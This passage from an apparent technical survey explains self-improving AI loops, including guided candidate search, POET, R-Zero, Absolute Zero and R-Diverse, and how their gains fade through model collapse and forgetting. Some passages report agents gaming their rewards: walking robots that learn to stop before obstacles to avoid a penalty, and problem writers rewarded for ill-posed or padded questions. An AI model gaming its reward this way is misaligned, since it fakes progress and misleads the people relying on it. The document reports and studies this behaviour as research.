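When each experiment is expensive, a system can't afford 25,600 attempts. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, add a statistical model that predicts which candidates deserve a test. The language model proposes many candidates. A Gaussian process, fitted to the results so far, then estimates each candidate's score and how uncertain that estimate is. In one version, the system ranks the candidates by

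predicted score + k × uncertainty

where k sets the value of exploring. With k = 1, a candidate with a predicted score of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.20 ranks above one with 0.80 and 0.05. The test result updates the Gaussian process, and the next round begins. When progress stalls, the language model can add new features to the description of the candidates, so that the search isn't confined to the options it began with.

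With a fixed language model, the method did well on three tasks, all tested by computer rather than in a laboratory. One task was to find better ways to train a small language model in five minutes. The method lowered the error from 1.0069 to 0.9342 bits per byte, while a search without the Gaussian process reached 0.9767 after about 255 runs. Yu, Song and colleagues therefore report a reduction 2.4 times as large. But they also describe a longer search without the Gaussian process, which reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. From the same starting value, the method's reduction is about 1.4 times as large as that search's.

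On the second task, designing part of an antibody, the predicted binding energy was 18.2% lower than with the language model alone. This was about as good as the result from a specialised method. On the third task, designing small molecules to meet two goals at once, the combined score was more than 60% higher than with either the language model or a conventional statistical search.

Yu, Song and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model to search well. They recorded the candidates at each stage of long searches by a strong model, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to propose the ones that ranked highly. In some versions, the smaller model also learned to write a short reason for each proposal. It then proposed candidates in the same loop, with the Gaussian process still ranking them.

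On the five-minute training task, where lower scores are better, the original small model scored 0.9965 and the fine-tuned one 0.9829. But the original model scored 0.9825 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning with reasons gave the best result, 0.9788, which is only slightly better than reasoning alone. All these scores are much worse than the 0.9342 from the main search.

The effect was clearer for molecules. The original small model scored 16.5, while the fine-tuned one scored 22.3 without reasons and 26.7 with them. Its teacher model scored 24.5, but results varied enough between runs that the fine-tuned model's lead over its teacher is uncertain.

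### Whether one problem helps with the next

TTT-Discover does not reuse its retrained model after a run, and each new run starts from the original gpt-oss-120b. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the retrained model as only a means to a single solution, and they did not test whether a model trained on one problem does better on another. People can save the solution in a database or include it in a new prompt. Without some further step, though, solving 50 problems does not make the 51st easier for the model.

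Something more general could carry over to other problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem improved a model's answers to others from the same dataset. A model that learns to write fast kernels for one operation may likewise learn to merge memory operations in the next. But intensive training on one problem can also narrow the model, as the two favourite ideas in the pre-training experiment show, and the narrowed model could be a worse starting point than the original.

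Yu, Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of transfer. They left two of the five antibody targets out of training, and the fine-tuned model did as well on those two as a model that had trained on them. In a harder test, they trained the small model only on records from the language-model and molecule tasks. On four of the five antibody targets, it matched or beat the model trained on antibodies, and it clearly beat the original model. The exception was a target whose few good solutions required the model to invent an unfamiliar sequence pattern.

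These results suggest that a model can learn how to search, for example when to refine a promising family of designs and when to leave it. They don't yet show that a model can keep making discoveries by training on its own earlier ones, because the records came from a stronger teacher, the model was trained only once, and the Gaussian process still chose among the proposals. The exception also occurred where knowledge of the particular subject mattered most.

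A simple experiment could test the same thing for TTT-Discover. Researchers could take the model retrained on the first autocorrelation problem, start it on Erdős's problem with an empty archive, and count how many steps it needs to reach 0.380876. For comparison, the original model would get the same number of attempts at Erdős's problem. Repeating this along a chain of ten problems would show whether the retrained model's advantage grows, stays the same or becomes a disadvantage as training narrows the model.

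## How the loop obtains new problems

Someone would have to supply the ten problems in such a chain, and any fixed list of problems eventually stops being useful. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and succeeds half the time on each, nearly every group contains both. Once it succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about 16 of the 1,000 groups still contain a failure, and the rest have no effect on training. Training therefore leaves fewer problems of middling difficulty, so a longer run on the same list gains very little.

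Unless people keep adding harder problems, the system has to produce its own.

### Opponents that keep pace

Self-play in games is the simplest way to obtain new problems. A player that trains against a fixed opponent soon learns little from winning. It wins about 91% of games when it is 400 Elo points above its opponent, and 99% when it is 800 points above. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does, and each side keeps winning about half of the decisive games.

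Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that an opponent in a game has to get better to stay challenging, because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won.

Self-play can still cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again to beat scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but the player never improves. Developers reduce this risk by training against a mixture of opponents.

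Self-play also leaves the game unchanged. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of competition at Go will produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics, and conclude that the environment has to change too.

### POET: inventing obstacle courses

POET invents tasks and learns to solve them in the same run. Its tasks are two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged robot to cross. A small neural network, called the agent, controls the robot's hips and knees. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 points for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

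A run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

1. POET trains each agent on its own course. It tries 512 randomly altered versions of the agent's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well. This method is called evolution strategies.
2. At intervals, it copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and randomly changes the obstacles, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps.
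3. It tries the parent course's agent on each new course. A score below 50 means the course is too hard for now, and a score above 300 means it is too easy. POET rejects both kinds and gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
4. It tests agents from other courses on each course, both as they are and after one step of training. If one of them beats the course's own agent, a copy takes over.
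5. When the number of active courses exceeds a limit (20 in the main experiment), it retires the oldest.

The lower limit of 50 lets POET keep courses that no agent can finish yet. An agent that gets partway may score 60, which suggests that it could learn the rest. An earlier system, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if an existing agent could solve it, so its mazes became harder only by random drift.

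Transfers between courses (step 4) can help in unexpected ways. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a new course with small stumps from the flat one, and a copy of the agent kept stumbling there until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright agent back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent given the same amount of computation. Without the transfer, the original agent still did not stand after another 3,000 rounds of training.

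### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and Lehman's team took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents directly on them with the same method. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below the pass mark of 230. The agents had learned to walk up to a dangerous obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

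Training worked better when the researchers started an agent on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a target course. This approach often succeeded on the easiest of three classes of difficult courses, but failed on the two harder classes. Courses in the hardest class had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in a standard benchmark course.

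These comparisons favour POET in two ways. First, POET had already solved the target courses, so the results don't show that it would do better on a course somebody else chose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. Second, the gradual approach received only as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. POET had used many more on other courses before anyone knew which line would succeed.

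Comparing POET with and without transfers is a fairer test, because both versions invent their own courses. Without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. This is direct evidence for stepping stones, since agents solved the hardest courses only when they could bring skills from other courses.

### Counting new environments

POET could change only a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps, so it could create only a limited range of courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that gives the height of the ground at every point along the course. Random changes can add neurons and connections to this network, so in theory it can describe a landscape of any shape.

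Two such networks can look different and still produce similar courses, so the researchers instead measured novelty by comparing how the agents rank on each course. Suppose agent A walks best on flat ground, B comes second, and C comes last because it wastes energy by keeping one leg raised. With ranks scaled from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst, flat ground is described as (0.5, 0, −0.5). On high stumps, the raised leg is an advantage and the order reverses, which gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between these descriptions is √2 (about 1.41). A hilly course where the agents also rank A, B, C is at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

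The team measured progress by counting the novel courses that each system had created and solved, a measure called ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents produced so far and the system later solved it. The first condition excludes courses that an earlier agent could already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the Uber team's own summary, reports that the original POET's count levelled off after 20,000 rounds, while the new version's kept rising throughout the run.

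This shows that the new version kept innovating for longer, but the count rises by one for any qualifying course, whether solving it takes a new way of moving or a small adjustment to an old one. Because the total can't fall, it can keep rising even as discoveries become rarer. It doesn't show whether later solutions depended on earlier ones, and every course it includes is still a landscape to walk across. The new version also changed the terrain, the measure of novelty and the rule for transfers, so comparing the two counts can't show which change mattered most.

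*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to write environments as program code, so they aren't restricted to one kind of landscape. It builds on OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. A program can describe a maze, a ball game or a machine with moving parts, so the designers don't have to list in advance everything that may vary. But the tasks are still limited to those the language model can write and the agent can learn.

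### Models that write their own exercises

Language models can also write their own exercises. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. It trains the proposer while the solver stays fixed, then trains the solver on the new questions, and repeats.

R-Zero has no answer key, so it estimates difficulty from how far the solver agrees with itself. The solver answers each question several times, and p is the share of its attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer's reward is

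1 − 2|p − ½|

If p is 0.5, the reward is 1. If p is 0.9, the solver nearly always gives the same answer, and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If p is 0.1, meaning that ten attempts gave ten different answers, the reward is also 0.2. The proposer therefore learns to write questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree.

To train the solver, the system keeps questions of medium difficulty and treats the most common answer to each as correct. If 50% of attempts at a question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, training reinforces the wrong answer.

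A badly written question can also earn a high reward. "A train travels at 60 kilometres an hour. How far does it go?" has no answer, but half of the solver's attempts might assume a one-hour journey and the rest various other times. The proposer would then receive the full reward of 1. Dineen and RRV's team used a version of R-Zero that treats the proposer's own answers as the answer key. They found that 56–81% of those answers were correct in the first round but only about 32–39% in the last.

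### Answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid the vote by having a computer work out the answers. A single model acts as both proposer and solver. Each exercise involves a short program in the language Python, an input and the output the program produces from it. The solver has to do one of three things:

- predict the output from the program and the input;
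- find an input that gives a stated output;
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs, with a short description.

The system runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times. The researchers supplied only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the model saw some of its earlier exercises and had to write different ones.

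Running code lets a proposer set exercises that are much harder to solve than to write. For example, the proposer could write a program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and rejects all other inputs, run it on two large primes, and ask the solver to find inputs that give the product. The solver then has to factorise the product, which is much harder than multiplying the primes. The computer can check any answer immediately, even if neither role could have found it.

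The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts the solver gets right, except that it is zero when r is 0 or 1. It differs from R-Zero's reward mainly on hard questions:

| Share of attempts | R-Zero, share that agree | Absolute Zero, share that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this formula, the proposer usually gets nothing for an almost impossible exercise, because the solver is likely to fail every attempt. If the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability s, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)^8, which is highest when s is about 26%.

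The exercises also improved the models on tasks very different from those they had trained on. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, although every exercise was about code. Its overall average for programming and mathematics was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best competing model, which had trained on 57,000 problems from a curated collection. But the competing model had started from a general version of the model, not the programming version. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 when it started from the same general version, slightly less than the competing model.

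Training the proposer to write better exercises accounted for little of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model's average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they instead stopped showing the proposer its earlier exercises, the average fell to 43.8. They ran these tests on only one model, but the results suggest that variety mattered more than training the proposer to find the right difficulty.

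Other researchers have extended the approach beyond text and code. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that turns the proposer's ideas into images for the solver to reason about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that earlier methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data. *LongZero* (2026) lists further versions for games and agents. But a literature survey, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), found that most work still concerns subjects where answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming.

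### How problem writers run out of variety

If one kind of question earns a high reward, the proposer may write little else. R-Zero tries to prevent this by grouping the questions in each batch that have similar wording and penalising each question according to the size of its group. If a quarter of the batch falls into one group, the reward for each question in that group drops by 0.25 times a fixed weight.

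In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty can fall while the questions become more repetitive. They identified two kinds of false diversity. Local diversity illusion arises because the penalty covers only the current batch, so a proposer can write different questions within each batch and still return to the same ones in later rounds. Surface diversity illusion arises because the penalty compares words. For example, a puzzle about chicken and rabbit legs and one about the wheels of different vehicles may share few words but need the same calculation.

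Their system, R-Diverse, deals with the second problem by having another model translate each question into a short Python solution with general variable names. The puzzles about legs and wheels then become nearly the same program. To deal with the first problem, it keeps a memory of earlier questions and subtracts from the reward a penalty of

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

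where both similarities compare the new question's program with those in memory. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.25. R-Diverse uses min(p, 1 − p) as its difficulty reward, half of R-Zero's formula, so this penalty removes half of the highest possible reward. The solver also practises some older questions to avoid forgetting how to solve them.

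The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

The smaller R-Zero model lost nearly everything it had gained, while R-Diverse was still improving in round 5. Removing the memory penalty and replay from R-Diverse lowered the smaller model's final score to 49.6, and going back to comparing words lowered it to 50.5. However, the solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 75 in all, so these results are limited evidence that improvement will last.

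The sharp fall may also depend on the set-up. Dineen and RRV's team ran their version of R-Zero for five rounds, and their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3 on six benchmarks, still well above the untrained model's 30.1. The 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 38.9 to 39.4. The two studies used different benchmark sets and answer keys, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

In these runs, most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. The larger solver's average accuracy on new questions, by the system's own measure, rose from 0.71 to 0.92, so most questions had become too easy to be useful. Measures based on wording hardly changed. Raising the proposer's sampling temperature to 1.5 did not help, because the proposer then wrote too few valid questions to fill a batch.

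Dineen and colleagues instead tried vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary. It never blocks the tokens needed for the format, and it blocks a different selection in every batch. The proposer can't rely on one stock phrase because some of its words may be blocked next time. Training can't override the block because a blocked token has a probability of exactly zero.

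With 25% of tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8, compared with 39.4 without blocking. The smaller model did slightly better with 15% blocked (39.3 against 38.3) but worse with 25% blocked (36.5). Dineen's team suggests that a larger model can more easily find other ways to express a question.

The researchers also tested whether vocabulary dropout improved the questions. They took the final questions written by the 8-billion-parameter proosers, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary-dropout set averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary set. This suggests that the method produced better training questions. But GPT-5-mini had confirmed the answers to only 20–31% of the questions in each set before filtering, so wrong answers remained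 a problem despite the greater variety.

### New kinds of problem or new versions of old ones

All these systems write problems that nobody has written before, but many could be trivial variations. A problem is new in a stronger sense if it requires a skill that earlier problems did not. POET sometimes produced such problems within the domain of walking. For example, stumps forced a crouching agent to stand up and jump. In Enhanced POET, agents learned to brace themselves before landing from a great height.

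The evidence that language models do the same is weaker. Li, He and their team collected 200 questions from each round of R-Diverse and had GPT-4o supply the answers. The original model solved 47.5% of the first-round questions and 39.0% of the fifth-round questions. The questions had become harder, but the model could still solve many of them without any of this training. GPT-4o also judged 53% of R-Diverse's latest questions to be equivalent to earlier ones. For R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

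Human examples still seem to supply much of the variety in new problems. Yu, Mou and their team had several language models write 1,000 tasks each without examples, then estimated how many distinct types of task each set contained. The two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, had an estimated 12.0 and 11.1 types. A collection of only 175 seed tasks had 20.0, and when a model could draw on the whole collection for examples, its tasks had 29.1. So a model can produce more variety than its examples contain, but it produces far less without them.

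People also chose the general kind of problem in each of these experiments. Absolute Zero's proposer can write many programs, but only for three types of exercise. R-Zero's proposer writes mathematics questions, and POET builds courses for walking. On this evidence, the systems mostly vary known kinds of problem. POET shows that such variation can lead to new skills, but none of the systems moved to a new field unless people extended the system.

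Selecting for suitable difficulty may also exclude the problems that a discovery loop most needs. If the solver fails every attempt at an important open question, Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward, just as it would for an unsolvable exercise. Training then makes the proposer less likely to generate such questions. POET can keep a course that no agent has finished because an agent still earns points for getting partway. A language-model proposer could also keep unsolved problems if partial solutions earned partial scores, as they do when the goal is a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound.

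## Why gains fade over repeated rounds

A steady supply of new problems doesn't guarantee continued improvement. The smaller R-Zero model received fresh questions in every round, yet it had lost nearly all its gains by the fifth. Such a decline may happen because retraining damages a model that still has plenty to learn, or because the loop has used up the information available to it. Better training methods might prevent the damage, but a loop that has run out of information has to get more from outside.

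### What a pass-or-fail check can teach

If a loop receives no new data, everything it learns about the outside world comes through its verifier. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

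bits. This is one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.0015 bits when p is 1 in 10,000. A pass at that rate is very informative (about 13 bits), but nearly every verdict is a fail, which the model could have predicted. A run of 25,600 such attempts yields about 38 bits in total. A graded score can carry more. If a timer distinguishes 1,000 equally likely running times, each measurement carries about ten bits.

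This limits the discovery of facts that a model can't work out for itself. Suppose exactly one of a trillion candidate molecules blocks a virus, and nothing the model knows favours any of them. Identifying it takes about 40 bits of information, so the loop needs at least 40 pass-or-fail experiments, however well it designs them. If each experiment tests a single molecule, the loop needs about half a trillion experiments on average.

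The limit doesn't apply to conclusions that follow from what the model already has. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power could deduce that move without playing a game. AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games against itself, and that computation made it a strong player using only the rules. Similarly, a proof can be a real discovery even though the axioms already imply the theorem.

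Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state the limit for a closed loop, in which generation and training use no outside signal about the ability the model is trying to acquire. Let P_t be the model's weights in round t, X the target ability and I(P_t; X) the information that the weights carry about X. Then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

so no round can add information about X. An answer key, an experiment or a new dataset lifts the restriction. The inequality leaves open how much more a closed loop can do with the information it already has.

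### Model collapse

Retraining can cause model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as a decline in performance as developers train successive generations of a model on more and more machine-generated data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output drift from the original data and lose variety.

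Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its proofs, and the next model learns from 100 of those proofs and reproduces their proportions exactly. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no example of the unusual method, in which case no later model will use it. After ten rounds, the chance that the method has vanished is about 84%. Its average share over many such experiments stays at 1%, but in each experiment it eventually has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only method left. A proof checker doesn't prevent this, because it accepts proofs by either method. Larger samples slow the loss, but a method used in one of every 10,000 proofs is about as likely to be missing from a sample of 10,000.

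Keeping the original data limits how much error builds up. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements, generates 100 artificial ones around its estimate, makes a new estimate from those alone and repeats. Every round adds as much expected squared error as the first, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large. If the model instead keeps all earlier measurements, real and artificial, round k adds only 1/k² as much. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times.

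However, accumulating data only keeps the error from growing without limit. Yi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that the estimate never moves closer to the truth, because artificial measurements contain no new information about it.

### Filtering by an outside verifier

A verifier can supply the missing information. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that even imperfect verifiers prevented collapse when models learned to calculate matrix eigenvalues and summarise news. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a filtered set of synthetic examples was more useful than the full human-written dataset.

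Yi and colleagues worked out where repeated filtering leads in linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of features x by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The model has to learn the true list of weights, θ*. The verifier has its own opinion of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an artificial data point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. They prove that with a suitable procedure, and with more accepted samples in later rounds without limit, the model's weights converge to θ_c. A stricter verifier gets them there faster but doesn't change the destination.

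If the value the verifier favours, θ_c, equals the true value, θ*, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve for a while and then get worse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier favours 10.5, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model and the verifier's value. A model that starts at 9 reaches about 10.01 after five rounds, then drifts towards 10.5. A researcher who saw only the first five rounds would expect further progress.

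Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for each digit, and the generator was retrained on that selection. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, the images degraded badly, and with weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The generator improved mainly because the filtering passed on what the verifier had learned from real images.

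This result still allows a loop to produce knowledge that its verifier doesn't contain. The regression verifier contains a fixed estimate of one correct answer, whereas a proof checker accepts valid proofs even of theorems that nobody has thought of. A model that converged to a proof checker would write only valid proofs, and it could still discover many new ones. The theory doesn't explain how a model would find them.

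In practice, a loop may need more data in later rounds to keep improving. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance rose and then fell when a loop trained on the same amount of filtered data each round. When the amount increased over successive rounds, performance improved more smoothly and mostly kept rising, although some of those runs also declined after very extensive training.

### Measuring what each round adds

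Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that appears before a loop's accuracy falls. They propose a measure called learnable information gain, and calculate it as follows:

1. They fit a small language model, with 160 million parameters, to the questions and answers from the previous round.
2. They measure how badly the small model predicts the text of the previous round and the text of the new round. The error is the average of −log(probability) over all tokens.
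3. They subtract the previous round's error from the new round's.

If the error is 1.2 on the previous round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the two rounds have the same distribution of text, the gain is zero. With a perfect fit and similar text lengths in both rounds, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy.

The measure captures less than its name suggests. A round with more gibberish than the last would be harder to predict, which would raise the gain even though the model could learn nothing useful from the gibberish. A brilliant solution written in a familiar style might hardly affect the gain. The measure can show that a loop has started to repeat itself, but a high value doesn't show that the loop is discovering anything.

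In the main demonstration, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Wang and colleagues date the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already dropped to 38.3% by round 8. They introduce the run as R-Zero, but elsewhere describe it as a plain loop without R-Zero's selection of questions. The run also checked answers against an answer key, whereas R-Zero relies on majority votes. Accuracy peaked in round 9 in the run they list separately as R-Zero.

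They ran five other methods for the same number of rounds:

| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy in round 15 | Accuracy with stopping rule (round) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% | 44.9% (6) |
| SPIN, another self-training method | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% | 46.6% (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) |
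| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) |

Every method declined, including R-Diverse, whose improvement over five rounds had looked more durable. The stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. The models it selected averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for the models from round 15. Testing each round's model on held-out problems and stopping when the score no longer improved did slightly better, at 47.0%, but the new rule needs no held-out problems.

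Stopping before performance declines preserves the best model so far but doesn't produce a better one. For innovation to continue, the peak would have to keep moving to later rounds and higher scores.

A lack of outside information can't explain every decline. The plain loop had an answer key in all 15 rounds, so the inequality for closed loops never applied to it, yet its accuracy fell further than any other method's. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems it could solve in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The model also became less reliable, whereas ordinary RLVR often narrows a model's range while making it more reliable.

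Adding new material did help. In the team's full system, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar examples, continuing with problems from public collections raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6 to 55.7. The team took only the questions from these collections, and the model wrote and checked its own answers, so the questions were the only new input from outside the loop.

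### Getting worse at the practised task

Training can also destroy a skill while the model is practising it. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming-competition problems. The reward was pass-or-fail, and most runs used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes rewarded attempts more likely. In one long run, the larger model's accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, even though the kind of task and the reward stayed the same.

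The main experiments linked ten "campaigns" of 20 steps, each starting from a model that the previous campaign had produced. In 36% of the larger model's campaigns, final accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the campaign's peak, and in 11% it was more than 30 points below. Lin also counts a severe collapse whenever final accuracy is below 30% of the peak. The average chain of ten campaigns had 2.6 such collapses, and every chain had at least one.

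Part of the typical drop may be measurement noise. The highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last one even if the model hasn't changed. If chance moves each reading by about 9 points, the expected difference is about 17 points, close to the average drop Lin measured. Noise can't explain the long run's fall from 81% to near zero, or the separate 50-step campaigns that peaked at or near 100% and ended below 10%.

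Lin compared several ways to limit the damage:

| Method | Final accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Final accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with records of earlier campaigns | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with records of earlier campaigns | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

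The system with records used the results of earlier campaigns to decide whether to repeat, shorten or reject a training plan. It helped the smaller model, but its effect on the larger one was too small to distinguish from chance. With early stopping, each campaign started from the previous campaign's peak model and ran for three more steps than that campaign had needed to reach its peak. GRPO helped the larger model keep its gains between campaigns, but accuracy still dropped by about 17 points within each campaign. When Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, two of three runs improved, and the third fell to zero in its last campaign.

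A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent collapse. Over three 50-step campaigns, training with a strong penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8% accuracy, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% without it. According to Lin, the penalty failed because it kept the model close to versions that earlier training had already damaged.

None of this amounts to sustained progress, because the larger model scored 25.0% before any training, slightly more than it did under the best intervention. But Lin's results differ on another set of held-out problems, where models that had been through five plain campaigns averaged 41.5%, compared with 34.2% for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. The collapses are real, but how much ability is lost seems to depend heavily on the test.

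### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Long retraining can also erase skills that the model no longer practises. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps one may harm another. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. It reduced forgetting when a network learned a series of image tasks or Atari games. Mixing in old problems, as R-Diverse does, is a simpler remedy.

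Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among models with similar performance on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when training moved their distribution of answers on the new task further. Ordinary improvements may therefore cause little forgetting, but a discovery loop sometimes has to make a very unlikely answer common, which requires a large move.

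Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the last, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units to random values.

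These networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the experiment doesn't show how soon this problem would appear in a discovery loop. STaR avoids it by starting each round's training from the original model. But the training set then has to contain everything worth keeping from earlier rounds, because nothing else carries over.

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In a much longer, carefully designed run, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds on 3,323 mathematical problems written in Lean (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*). This appears to be the longest published run in which a language model writes problems for itself and retrains on the results. POET, which used small networks, ran for more than 20,000 rounds.

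In each round, a solver tries every target problem eight times. For each target it has not yet solved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, writes an easier related problem. Lean checks all the proofs. A third copy, the guide, scores each invented problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × guide score

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30%.

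The guide keeps the conjecturer from earning rewards with useless problems. When Bailey and colleagues removed it, more than 80% of the invented problems ended in alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could learn from more of these problems than before, but it made less progress on the targets. When they also hid the targets from the conjecturer, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A conjecturer that was never retrained helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

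The solver's answers also need to stay varied. With CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its attempts at each problem soon became nearly identical, so they tended to succeed or fail together. Almost every invented problem then had a success rate of 0 or 1, which left the conjecturer with nothing to learn from. A version of REINFORCE that trains only on problems with a success rate of at most one half avoided this.

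To estimate how progress levels off, Bailey and colleagues fitted the share of target problems solved so far to the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

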